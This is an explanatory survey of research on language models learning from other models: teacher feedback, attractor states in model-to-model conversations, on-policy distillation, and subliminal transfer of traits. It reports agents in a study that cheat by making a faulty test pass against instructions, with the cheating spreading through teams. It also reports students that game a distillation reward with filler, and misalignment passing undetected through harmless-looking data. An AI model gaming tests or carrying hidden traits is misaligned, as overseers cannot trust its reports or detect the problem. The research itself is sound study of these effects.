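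A strong teacher may supply much of the reasoning, even without giving away the answer. In one grid puzzle, the solution was four copies of a shape arranged in a cross, and the student had reflected some of the copies instead of rotating them. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, listed the correct rotation for every arm, and the student then solved the puzzle. An automated check of the mathematics and language tasks found that at most 5% of teachers' messages leaked confidential information that made the problem trivial, but a message can pass that check and still supply most of the reasoning.

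### Why the student matters more than the teacher

Across the four tasks, which model was the student explained roughly 80–96% of the variation in gains between pairs, and which model was the teacher explained 1–13%. A one-billion-parameter model will struggle with olympiad mathematics no matter how good the explanation is. Part of the result also comes from how Cupiał and colleagues define the gain, because they include the improvement from retrying, which depends only on the student.

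Using corrections is also a separate ability from solving problems. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68% of problems on the first attempt and 81% after ten. Gemma 4 31B started at 58% and finished at 91%.

Developers still have good reason to choose a teacher carefully. For a given student, the best and worst teachers differed by an average of 9 to 16 percentage points in final accuracy, depending on the task. In about 30–41% of comparisons between two teachers of the same student, the teacher that was worse at solving the problems got better results. Teaching also requires finding the student's mistake and explaining it in a way the student can use.

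The second attempt, the first with feedback, produced 31–58% of the total gain, and the first five attempts produced 71–87%. Students correct slips and formatting errors quickly, and solved problems drop out, so the hardest problems are left for later attempts. The main experiment also showed the student only its most recent exchange with the teacher. In a follow-up with Gemma models, showing the student up to five exchanges improved results on mathematics and programming.

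In another follow-up, the researchers gave the teacher the correct answer. This raised final accuracy on the language puzzles from 19.5% to 46.3% but made little difference on mathematics and programming. Having the answer helped most where the teacher couldn't solve the problem itself.

### Training a model to use corrections

None of these students would retain what they learned after the conversation, because their weights did not change. Two papers from Google DeepMind use similar conversations to update the student's weights. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) turned mathematics and programming problems into lessons. The teacher could be a frozen copy of the student, because it had access to the correct answer or the results of a checking program. The student received a reward of 1 if it solved the problem within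 a limited number of turns and 0 otherwise.

Reinforcement learning on this reward made students better at using feedback in general. Students trained on mathematics also made better use of a teacher's comments on programming, and vice versa, which suggests that they had learned more than the solutions to particular problems.

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on the student's side of successful conversations, but it worked much less well than reinforcement learning. It used conversations collected once, before training, and discarded every failure. Reinforcement learning kept producing new conversations as the student improved, and also made the behaviour in unsuccessful ones less likely.

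Students trained this way also did better on problems with missing information, making fewer premature guesses, although they had trained only on complete problems. To encourage them to ask questions, Cook and colleagues added a preliminary stage. They replaced some of the student's wrong attempts with useful questions, written by a copy of the student that could see the answer, and fine-tuned the student on the resulting conversations. The student then asked for information more often, and reinforcement learning refined this behaviour.

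Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*. With a teacher's feedback on difficult mathematics problems, the trained model nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts helped only slightly. The untrained models tended to repeat their first answers, while the trained ones changed them more often. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more productive retrying as well as from better use of the teacher's comments.

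The researchers then also trained the model to predict the teacher's comments. The teacher had used the answer key to write them, but the model saw only the conversation. It learned to spot errors without the key, and could then play both teacher and student and correct itself. The outside information still came from the key, and entered the model's weights through training on the comments.

### Where unguided conversations end up

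In these lessons, an outside check determines when the student has succeeded. Two models talking freely have no such check, and each reply becomes the starting point for the next. If every reply were 5% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be more than four times as effusive as the first.

In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. For example, a ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. In a conversation between models, an attractor is a style or set of behaviours that the models settle into whatever the topic.

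In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for such states by having seven models debate copies of themselves and one another on 20 controversial subjects. Each debate lasted 20 turns, with one side arguing for and the other against. A separate program turned each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that messages with similar content and wording lay close together. The researchers subtracted the average for each topic to leave the differences between models.

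Debates between copies of the same model started from similar positions and moved apart, each debate towards a region typical of its model. The pattern remained when the researchers did not assign sides, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

Ko and Geiping's main score for how distinct these regions are is less convincing. It takes the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model, then divides it by the spread of the model's own messages. They treat values above one as a sign of separation, but the distance between two groups includes the spread within each, so the score cannot fall below one. Two groups that did not differ would score about two. The published scores run from 1.5 to 4.1, and half are below two.

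The researchers then measured how far a different partner pulled a model away from its usual endpoint. Let a be the position of model A's final message when it debates itself, b the same for model B, and m the position of A's final message when it debates B. Then

pull on A = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

A pull of 0 means that A did not move towards B's usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means that it moved the whole distance in that direction. The average pull was lowest for Claude Haiku, at 0.27, and highest for GPT-4.1 nano, at 0.67. Paired models ended up 23.6% closer together on average than when each debated itself. They also moved a long way in other directions, so the result was not just a blend of their two styles.

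The measure tends to be positive even without any influence, because chance variation in a also counts as movement towards b. The changes in what the models wrote are better evidence of influence. Another model rated every message for eight traits. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others did, and its partners started to do the same. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering.

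Models can grow more alike in style and still disagree. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral positions whichever side they had been given, while Grok stayed firmly in favour.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes the best-known attractor. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them only open-ended prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most were discussing cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages that stood for silence.

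Across 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and found no other comparable pattern. The behavior even appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave the model a specific, sometimes harmful, task or role.

Ko and Geiping discuss one possible explanation, which they credit to the writer Scott Alexander. On this account, each copy reflects its partner's positive tendencies back slightly more strongly, and the small differences compound. This fits the gradual progression but does not explain why the endpoint is spiritual.

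The pattern depends on the length of the conversation. When the copies could end the conversation at any point, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but had not reached the spiritual stage. Two agents left running overnight might therefore show the pattern, which a user who asks one question would never see.

Models other than Claude also show this pattern. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the spiritual stage in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

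The researchers then asked the model new questions with each finished conversation still in its context. Its answers shifted towards moral relativism and away from mechanistic explanations of the world. Most models also responded safely to harmful requests more often, especially after conversations that had reached the spiritual stage. But the conversations that reached that stage came largely from different models than those that didn't, and a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer. Much of the effect may therefore come from having any long, calm exchange in context. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest fine-tuning to make such effects last.

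### Cheating that spreads through a team

A model can also pick up bad habits from text it is given. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in teams of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code to get around the tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

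When the main model tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, was used, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic system had marked as accepted if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat could spread because agents take it as permission or because it shows them how to pass the test, and the experiments support both explanations. Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted but showed them no cheat, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who had an empty record and weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no label or author also raised the number who cheated, from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

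Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. In one experiment without labels, a warning in the team's chat cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the system had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

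The effect appeared in all the OpenAI models tested and in two open-weight models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also spread less completely through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

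All these agents had fixed weights, and the habit of cheating depended largely on the conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

The acceptance labels came from outside the models, from running real tests. This check made things worse because one of the tests was wrong. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. It is still unknown whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a model's training data.

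### Self-conversations as training data

Some developers train a model on conversations between copies of itself. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used this method to give three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) a consistent personality. Their eleven personas included humorous, loving, sycophantic and deliberately harmful ones.

For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements describing traits such as a willingness to tease people gently. The teacher, a larger model called GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts in that character. The student answered the same prompts as it normally would, and DPO training then made it more likely to give the teacher's answers and less likely to give its own.

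After that, the student produced its own training data. It wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a biography of itself, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both sides as the same persona. In one conversation, two sarcastic copies analysed watching paint dry in great detail. The researchers fine-tuned the student on all 12,000 texts. They found that the conversations were far more varied than the reflections, and that this variety improved the text the model wrote after training.

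Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly the personality had taken hold by starting each conversation with a reply from the original model, in its ordinary helpful tone. The trained model then continued the conversation, and a classifier predicted which of the eleven personas the continuation expressed. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of each persona's continuations it identifies with the share of its predictions that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

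| Model | After the teacher's examples | After reflections and self-conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The persona's main traits came from people, through the written statements and the teacher's answers. Training the student on its own texts made it express those traits more reliably. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the conversations from that of the reflections, or show how much other extra training in the same character would have helped.

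GLM 4.5 Air also judged the fully trained models' answers more coherent than those from the earlier stage in 75–88% of comparisons. It had been the teacher too, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and call for human raters.

The full procedure works for undesirable characters too. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67% to 54% with the harmful persona but only to 65% with the loving one. The researchers suspect the larger drop means the training worked, since one of the harmful persona's statements called for plausible but misleading advice.

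## Learning to copy a teacher's words and probabilities

Maiya and colleagues used a larger model's answers to give their students a personality. Developers more often use distillation, which trains a student to copy a teacher's text or probabilities, to pass on a larger model's abilities. The idea goes back to Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who in 2015 trained small networks to match the output probabilities of larger ones. A year later, Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush had the teacher write whole sentences and trained the student on those.

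### The limits of the teacher's text

When developers distil from text, they usually discard the teacher's answers that fail a check and fine-tune the student on the rest. The student picks up some of the teacher's knowledge and style, along with its mistakes and sometimes traits that no reader would notice in the text.

A student trained this way learns to predict each token from a passage the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue a passage it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the student gets 1% of tokens wrong, about 63% of its 100-token answers will contain at least one mistake, and the teacher's text has few examples of how to continue after one.

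Robotics has the same problem. A car that learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver has no examples of what to do once it has drifted onto the verge. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, which lets the learner act and then asks an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies this remedy to language models. One round of training has four steps:

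1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the response. At each position, it outputs its probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written up to that point. It does not write anything itself.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same position.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer, and the updated student writes the next batch of responses.

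For a prompt x and a response y with T tokens, the usual loss is

loss = (1/T) Σ KL( student(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ), summed over positions t = 1 to T

Suppose a student works out 17 × 6 as "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 48, so 108", and that each number is one token. The student gave 48 a probability of 30%, and the teacher gives it 1%. The logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's is −3.4, so training makes 48 much less likely there. Both models give 60 a probability near 100%, so training changes almost nothing at that token. A reward for the final answer would have indicated only that something in the line was wrong.

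Computing the full KL divergence requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. To save effort, many developers use only the most probable tokens, or only the token that the student wrote. Those who use only the student's token treat its log-ratio, such as the −3.4 above, as a reward. Over many samples, the log-ratio averages out to minus the KL divergence, so this estimate is noisy but unbiased.

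The method takes more compute than training on a fixed set of text, because the student has to keep writing new responses. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) points out that training agents this way also requires live interaction with their environment.

Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues set out the approach in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2024), with a choice of several measures of the distance between teacher and student. MiniLLM, by Yuxian Gu and colleagues, pursued the same goal with tools from reinforcement learning. A 2025 article from the company Thinking Machines Lab popularised the version that scores only the student's chosen token, according to Zhang's *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

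By then the method had entered commercial training. The developers of Qwen3 used it to pass abilities from large models to small ones, and those of GLM-5 used it to stop later stages of training from undoing earlier ones. By 2026 it had become a common way to merge specialist models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one expert for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. A single student then learned from both, and the type of task determined which expert supplied the probabilities. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same procedure with seven specialists. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from specialists and, in areas none of them covered, from an earlier version of itself, to limit forgetting.

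Motif 3's developers turned off all automatic grading during this stage, so the student could get outside information about which answers were right only through the specialists, which had learned it in their own training.

### Two directions of KL

The loss above, KL(student ‖ teacher), is called reverse KL, and KL(teacher ‖ student) is called forward KL. The choice between them matters when the student has not yet matched its teacher or is too small to do so.

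Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The teacher splits its probability almost evenly between the first two and rarely gives the third. Student A spreads its probability over all three answers, while student B nearly always gives the first.

| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Second answer | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Third answer | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
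| Forward KL from the teacher | | 0.32 | 1.24 |
| Reverse KL from the teacher | | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Forward KL weights each answer by the teacher's probability. Student B does badly because it almost never gives the second answer, which the teacher gives about half the time. That answer adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.02), or 1.57, to its total. Reverse KL weights each answer by the student's probability, so the second answer adds very little to student B's total. Student A now does worse, because it gives the third answer a third of the time.

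Training with forward KL therefore tends to spread a student's probability over everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL allows the student to concentrate on a single good answer. If the third answer is nonsense, student B is clearly the better model to talk to, which helps explain why reverse KL became the usual choice for generating text. However, reverse KL also tends to make the student's answers less varied. Ordinary fine-tuning on text sampled from a teacher amounts to training with forward KL, because its next-token loss, averaged over enough samples, equals forward KL plus a constant.

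### Skills without facts

The choice of direction also affects what a student can learn. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) separated knowledge from skill by inventing 25 operations on digits. A random table of 100 entries defined each operation, so a model could not work out one entry from the others and had to memorise them all.

The researchers first taught the students 20 of the operations and how to chain them, with each step using the previous result. One teacher then learned the other five operations. Another learned to work through branching calculations, which require holding one result while computing another. The students learned from one teacher or the other by on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

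On average across four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, students of the branching teacher solved 79.1% of calculations with branching patterns they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for a control group whose teacher had no extra skill. But students of the teacher with extra facts answered only 13.1% of simple questions about the new operations correctly, and 0.5% of chains of those operations. They set out each chain correctly but filled in the wrong numbers.

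Switching to forward KL raised accuracy on the simple questions from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. These scores were almost the same whether the student or the teacher had written the text, so the older approach of training on the teacher's text works about as well for learning facts.

This is because reverse KL weights every token by the student's own probability. Suppose a student gives the correct fact a probability of one in a million and puts the rest on a wrong one, while the teacher gives the correct fact 90% and the wrong one 10%. In an idealised model with a separate adjustable score for each token, the first update under forward KL raises the correct fact's score more than 50,000 times as much as under reverse KL. If the student learns only from the tokens it writes, it will almost never write the correct fact, so it rarely gets the correction.

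Tang and Yang found a similar pattern outside the artificial task. They trained one teacher on 809 questions about facts from 2026, and it then answered 84.6% of them correctly. After distillation with reverse KL, their Qwen3-4B student's score on these questions fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. A mathematics teacher that scored 43.8% raised the student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%, so even the skill transferred only partly. On the artificial tasks, this model did best with ToDi, a method that mixes forward and reverse KL token by token, scoring 64% on facts and 86% on branching calculations.

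The same weakness can make training fail over a single formatting token. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which uses a different marker to end its responses. The teacher gave the student's marker almost no probability, so training suppressed it. The student hardly ever produced the teacher's marker, so it didn't learn to use that one. As a result, it failed to stop, and its responses became longer and more repetitive.

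The loss barely reflected the problem, because when a text already repeats itself, the teacher also tends to predict more repetition. The two models therefore continued to agree closely while the responses deteriorated, which Zhang and colleagues call "spurious agreement". The teacher's weights are fixed, but there is still a feedback loop, because the student's behaviour determines which texts the teacher makes predictions on. Giving both models the same end marker solved the problem.

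For less obvious mismatches, the researchers propose using forward KL only at positions where the student gives too little probability to tokens the teacher favours. With a Qwen3-4B-Base student, this raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 25.0% to 27.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 20.9%, although an earlier method with a simpler switching rule reached 19.1%. Each training step took 2.5–6.8% longer.

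### Stronger teachers that teach worse

A developer would normally choose the most capable teacher available. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, found that this can backfire. Their student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which averaged 4.5% on seven mathematics tests. The teachers were two Qwen3 models that had gone through GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. The teacher with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 50.2% and the one with 4 billion averaged 65.4%. The student's averages after distillation were:

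| Version of the training | 1.7B teacher | 4B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| With clipped log-ratios | 28.6 | 28.1 |
| With compressed log-ratios | 30.4 | 26.8 |

The stronger teacher's student scored lower every time, but by at most 3.6 points. Wang and colleagues describe a larger failure, in which the 4B teacher's student stayed near 2% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. In their final results, they report 13.5% for what appears to be the same set-up, so the size of the effect is unclear.

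To explain it, they measured whether the teacher's probabilities distinguish the student's correct responses from its wrong ones. For each response, they averaged the log-ratio of teacher to student probability over all tokens. Then

informativeness = (mean log-ratio for correct responses) − (mean log-ratio for wrong responses)

If the averages are −0.2 for correct responses and −0.5 for wrong ones, informativeness is 0.3, and training pushes the student towards responses like the correct ones. If informativeness is negative, the teacher's corrections push the student towards responses like the wrong ones. This can happen when the teacher writes out solutions very differently from the student, because the probabilities then reflect style more than correctness.

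The 4B teacher's informativeness stayed negative throughout training. Informativeness stayed near zero for two teachers not trained with GRPO, and their students improved quickly and then levelled off. The successful 1.7B teacher's informativeness began below zero and later rose above it, at the same time as a late surge in its student's accuracy. The measure therefore tracks success well across these four runs, but early measurements would not have identified the best teacher.

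The mismatch also depends on the student. When Wang and colleagues started from the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been post-trained, the student did slightly better with the 4B teacher than with the smaller one, averaging 34.4% rather than 33.4% on four competitions.

The same experiments exposed a flaw in averaging the log-ratio over a response. A wrong response with 100 tokens and a total log-ratio of −20 averages −0.2 per token. If the student adds 900 tokens of filler on which the two models agree, the average rises to −0.02. In other runs, the student learned to write a safe opening such as "We are given the problem" and stop before reasoning. In both cases, the measured reward rose as accuracy fell.

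Wang and colleagues address this by limiting extreme log-ratios in one of two ways. Clipping cuts them off at fixed bounds, while compression replaces a log-ratio a with sign(a) · log(1 + |a|), so that −20 becomes about −3. Compression keeps more of the teacher's ranking and worked better with the smaller teacher, but clipping worked better with the larger one, perhaps because much of what compression preserved was noise.

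They also gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The distilled students did far better than the original model in the first few attempts, but the original model caught up with more attempts. This suggests that distillation mostly raised the probability of solutions the student could already find. Tang and Yang note a conflicting result from Qwen3's developers, who reported that the share of problems solved within 64 attempts rose after distillation but not after reinforcement learning.

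### Learning that stops early

Students can also stop improving while still far from their teachers. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed seven student-teacher pairs through 200 updates. Two of the teachers were versions of the student after further reinforcement learning, and the other five were larger models.

| Student | Teacher | Largest fall in loss | Gain in accuracy (points) | Share of gap to teacher closed |
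|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Itself after RL on code | 99.5% | 7.7 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 40.5% | 0.8 | 13% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Itself after RL on mathematics | 96.3% | 12.0 | 71% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-7B | 37.7% | 6.3 | 20% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 34.3% | 2.8 | 16% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after RL on mathematics | 65.1% | 22.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 2.1 | 14% |

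Students taught by improved versions of themselves came close to matching their teachers, while students of other teachers levelled off early. But the largest gain in accuracy, 22.8 points, came from a larger teacher. When a teacher is far ahead of its student, closing half the gap can raise accuracy more than nearly matching a teacher that is only slightly ahead.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in weights that an update calls for. In the limit of very small updates, the speed of learning depends largely on

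learning signal = |gradient|² / (2 · loss)

In the runs with larger teachers that the researchers examined, the estimated gradient fell by about a factor of ten while more than 60% of the loss remained. The student's predictions still differed from the teacher's, but the difference no longer changed the student much. The estimate comes from noisy training logs, and the researchers say it does not establish why the gradient weakened.

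They can partly explain the successes. They proved that, under certain conditions, on-policy distillation keeps reducing the loss if the teacher's weights are close enough to the student's. Reinforcement learning had moved the weights of the two self-derived teachers only 0.03% and 0.5% from their starting points. The remedy is to use a teacher that started from the same model as the student, as developers often do when they merge specialist models. This doesn't help developers who want to shrink a large model into a small one.

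Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text first, to bring the two closer, didn't help in the two cases where Zhao and colleagues followed it with on-policy distillation. Final accuracy was 40.2% with this step and 42.7% without it in one case, and 22.6% and 22.7% in the other. Zhang and colleagues recommend the step, but their students were raw base models, which probably had more to gain from it than models that were already post-trained.

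### Faulty openings

On-policy distillation deliberately has the teacher predict what comes next in text the student has written, and some of that text is hard to recover from. In the example of 17 × 6, the student had written "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 48, so". The teacher may now give a high probability to 108, the sum of 60 and 48, and some to a word like "Wait", which would begin a correction. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this situation prefix failure in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*.

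The direction of KL affects which continuations get the most weight in training. Reverse KL favors what the student was already likely to write, so the continuation "108" dominates and the correction "Wait" has little effect. Forward KL gives "Wait" more weight, but the student rarely writes such words itself, and forcing it to can make training unstable.

Even a perfect teacher would have trouble teaching a complete correction this way. At the position after "so", its probabilities can favour "Wait". But the student's text is already finished, so the next position follows 108 rather than "Wait". The best continuation there may be "Wait" again, and the same can happen at later positions. The student sees many places where a correction could begin, but never the sentence "7 × 6 is 42".

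Other experiments show how much a faulty opening affects the teacher. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) cut off students' responses at various points and had the teacher finish them. As the opening got longer, the teacher's accuracy held steady or improved if the student's original answer was correct, but fell markedly if it was wrong, even though the teacher had a reference solution in its prompt.

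The method therefore trains on only the early part of a wrong response, up to the point where the teacher typically becomes more uncertain than it is on correct responses. It applies reverse KL to that part, because reverse KL penalises the student's overconfident tokens more strongly, and forward KL to the whole of a correct response. This improved on plain self-distillation for Qwen3 models of three sizes.

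In Jiang and colleagues' method, the teacher instead rewrites the student's attempt, and the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for the rewritten version, using forward KL. This partly returns to training on teacher-written text, but the rewrite stays closer to the student's own approach. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, a Qwen3-4B student's average on five mathematics tests rose from 33.3% to 37.9%, compared with 35.8% for standard on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which needs no teacher, came close at 37.1%.

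### A teacher that has seen the solution

A developer without a stronger model can use a model as its own teacher by giving the teacher extra information. In on-policy self-distillation, the student is given only the problem and writes a response. The teacher is the same model with a reference solution added to its prompt, and it supplies probabilities for each token of the student's response. The aim is to use the solution during training to improve how the model answers without it.

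*VISTA* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared self-distillation with other ways of training Qwen3-8B, which averaged 61.8% on three mathematics competitions beforehand. Fine-tuning on the solutions lowered the average to 59.8%, while GRPO raised it to 64.0% and self-distillation to 64.8%.

But the teacher's probabilities can depend on the solution in ways that are useless to the student. In one case that Ding and colleagues examined, the student wrote "We saw in the" and then referred to the numerator of the expression it was working on, whereas the teacher continued the same words with "reference solution". Training on such probabilities can lead a student to cite a document it doesn't have, and can suppress valid reasoning that differs from the reference.

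Their remedy is to let the teacher learn from the student as well. When a response reaches the correct answer, they adjust the teacher towards the student at the 16 or so positions where the two disagree most. Over training, the share of the teacher's own responses that mentioned the reference fell from 63% to 48%, which is still high, and the student's average rose to 66.9%. Adjusting the teacher on wrong responses gave a student average of 64.5%, slightly worse than leaving the teacher unchanged. They did not report how often the students cited a reference.

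A teacher that has access to the solution can also succeed every time without helping the student learn. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a task in which the model writes a string of zeros and ones and succeeds if they are all the same. The student chooses each digit by a fair coin toss, so with ten digits it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's string and repeats it throughout, which always succeeds. But the student's earlier digits don't help predict its last one. Averaged over many strings, the teacher's prediction at every position is therefore 50% zero and 50% one. The student already chooses digits with those probabilities, so it learns nothing.

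*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, proposes a test for what the teacher may see. Information is safe if the student could reconstruct it from what it will have when it is used, and harmful if the student could only memorise or assume it. A complete worked solution is among the riskier things to show the teacher. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) instead gives the teacher more abstract guidance that omits the solution steps.

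More recent experiments suggest that the solution may not have caused the improvement. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained students to match the teacher that had the solution, using ordinary forward KL. This made the students worse. Qwen3-1.7B's responses shrank from about 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 14.8% to 9.4%. A model that already has the solution has little need to explore or double-check, and the student learned to skip these steps without having the solution.

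Many researchers use a version of the loss that caps each token's contribution, and this does improve students. A study by He and colleagues found that it works by moving students away from the teacher. With a cap as low as theirs, the update excludes tokens to which the teacher gives more probability than the student. It keeps tokens to which the teacher gives less probability, and the loss on these falls when the student makes them even more likely. "Wait" is a typical example. Under this loss, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, its responses more than doubled in length, and its distance from the teacher grew.

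They then deliberately reversed the teaching. If the student gives a token probability p and the teacher gives it q, the new target is proportional to p²/q. Suppose the student gives "Wait" 10% and everything else 90%, while the teacher gives them 2% and 98%. The target for "Wait" is then 38%. The full-strength version raised accuracy quickly, but the responses kept growing until they all hit the length limit and accuracy fell to zero. A gentler version, with a target of about 12% in the same example, brought Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 73.3%.

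The reversed training worked nearly as well when the teacher's prompt contained the solution to a different problem, and Qwen3-8B reached 71.5%. That solution held no information about the problem at hand, so the improvement must have come largely from abilities the model already had. He and colleagues had also switched off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the same model with that mode on scored 72.3% on this competition before any further training.

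## Traits that pass from teacher to student unseen

A student model can pick up traits that aren't apparent in its teacher's text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model trained only on another model's lists of numbers can acquire that model's favourite animal or its tendency to give harmful answers. *Nature* published a later version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

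### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

The main experiment used a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Cloud and colleagues gave one copy, the teacher, a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that told it to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". The researchers discarded any continuation that contained anything but numbers in the required format. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the rest, without giving it the prompt about owls.

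The researchers then asked the student for its favourite animal in many different ways. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports a rise of 48 percentage points for owls.

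The neutral teacher's student is an important control, because fine-tuning on any numbers can change a model's answers about animals. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) saw such shifts in both directions with neutral teachers, especially for animals the model already favoured.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning about mathematics. In the most worrying version, the teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. This teacher's students still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

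*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a teacher prompted to be malicious. Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 0% of the time before it trained on the teacher's numbers and 29.5% afterwards. Its preference for owls rose from 1.1% to 30.7%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points between runs. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.6% misaligned answers.

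Cloud and colleagues also looked for the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify the examples, showed models many examples within a conversation, and read examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits.

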